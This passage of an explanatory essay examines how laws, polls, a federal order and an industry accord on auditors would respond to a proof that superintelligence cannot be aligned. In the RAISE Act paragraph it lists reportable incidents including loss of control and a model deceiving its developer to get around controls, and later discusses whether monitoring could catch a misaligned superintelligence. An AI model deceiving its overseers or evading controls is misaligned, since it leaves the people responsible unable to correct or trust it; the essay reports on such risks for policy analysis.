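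If the statement were law, a lack of consensus would be enough to stop development, even without an impossibility proof. A proof would matter later, by making consensus much harder to reach. As with the Californian and Swedish conditions on nuclear waste, however, the result would depend on who decides whether developers have met the condition, and the statement doesn't name anyone. What the ban covers is also open to argument. The statement describes superintelligence as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the institute's press release uses "most". A developer could build a system that meets the second description but not the first.

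The public seems to support the idea. In a US poll reported in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. In a February 2026 survey of 1,004 likely voters, more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The institute campaigns for regulation and published both polls, and respondents could agree without giving anything up. Still, the margins are large enough that different wording would probably not reverse them.

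### What present rules would allow

Current state laws mostly require developers to disclose information. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours or face fines of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat offences, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). California has had a similar law in force since January 2026, and one in Illinois starts in 2027.

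A proof could affect what companies have to write under these laws. Large developers must describe how they review their safety measures when deciding whether to release a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. An accepted proof would make that description harder to write convincingly. New York also prohibits developers from making false or misleading statements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company that advertised guaranteed alignment after such a proof might get into legal trouble, but one that admitted the risk could probably carry on.

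The proof would not count as a safety incident either. The incidents listed in the amendment's text, published by the New York State Senate, are all events that have already happened when they are reported. They include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly increases the risk of catastrophe.

New York nearly had a law that could have done more. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" (Future of Privacy Forum, *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2025). Under that rule, the state could have argued that releasing a superintelligence nobody can align is unreasonable. Michael Atleson, a lawyer quoted in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, called such duties "fundamentally different"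 from describing risks. The bill lost that prohibition in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul (encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). Hochul has since suggested that the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

A June 2026 federal order invites companies to give security agencies early access to their most capable models. It doesn't give the government authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The September accord, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

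In December the six companies agreed that each would form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that these controls are to monitor the alignment of models in critical areas. Minimum standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. But the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

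The auditors might be the first who have to respond to an impossibility proof. Under the accord, they assess whether a company's controls work. If nobody can verify alignment, an honest auditor could confirm that a company monitors its models, but not that the monitoring would catch a misaligned superintelligence. A refusal to sign could alarm the board or investors. An auditor could also avoid the problem by checking only that the company followed its own procedures, much as aircraft regulators examine how companies write software.

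### Would there be enough time?

Governments have usually responded slowly to impossibility results. The ABM Treaty came four years after Bethe and Garwin's article. American agencies reduced their support for machine translation about six years after Bar-Hillel's argument, and the Pentagon took six to eight years to cancel its boost-phase projects. If a proof published in January 2027 took as long to have an effect, it would start to slow AI between 2031 and 2035.

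That may be too late. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Such AI need not be superintelligent, but it could speed up work on superintelligence. Companies could also use it to search for ways around the proof. Researchers at Los Alamos, without AI, took about a year to find a way around the failure of their first hydrogen bomb design.

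The forecast could be several years too early, and some decisions have been much faster. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing reactor licences two months after a court rejected its findings on waste. In both cases somebody already had the power to withhold approval, and a rule or company standard for when to use it. No law like the one on reactors yet requires evidence that a superintelligence is aligned before it is released.
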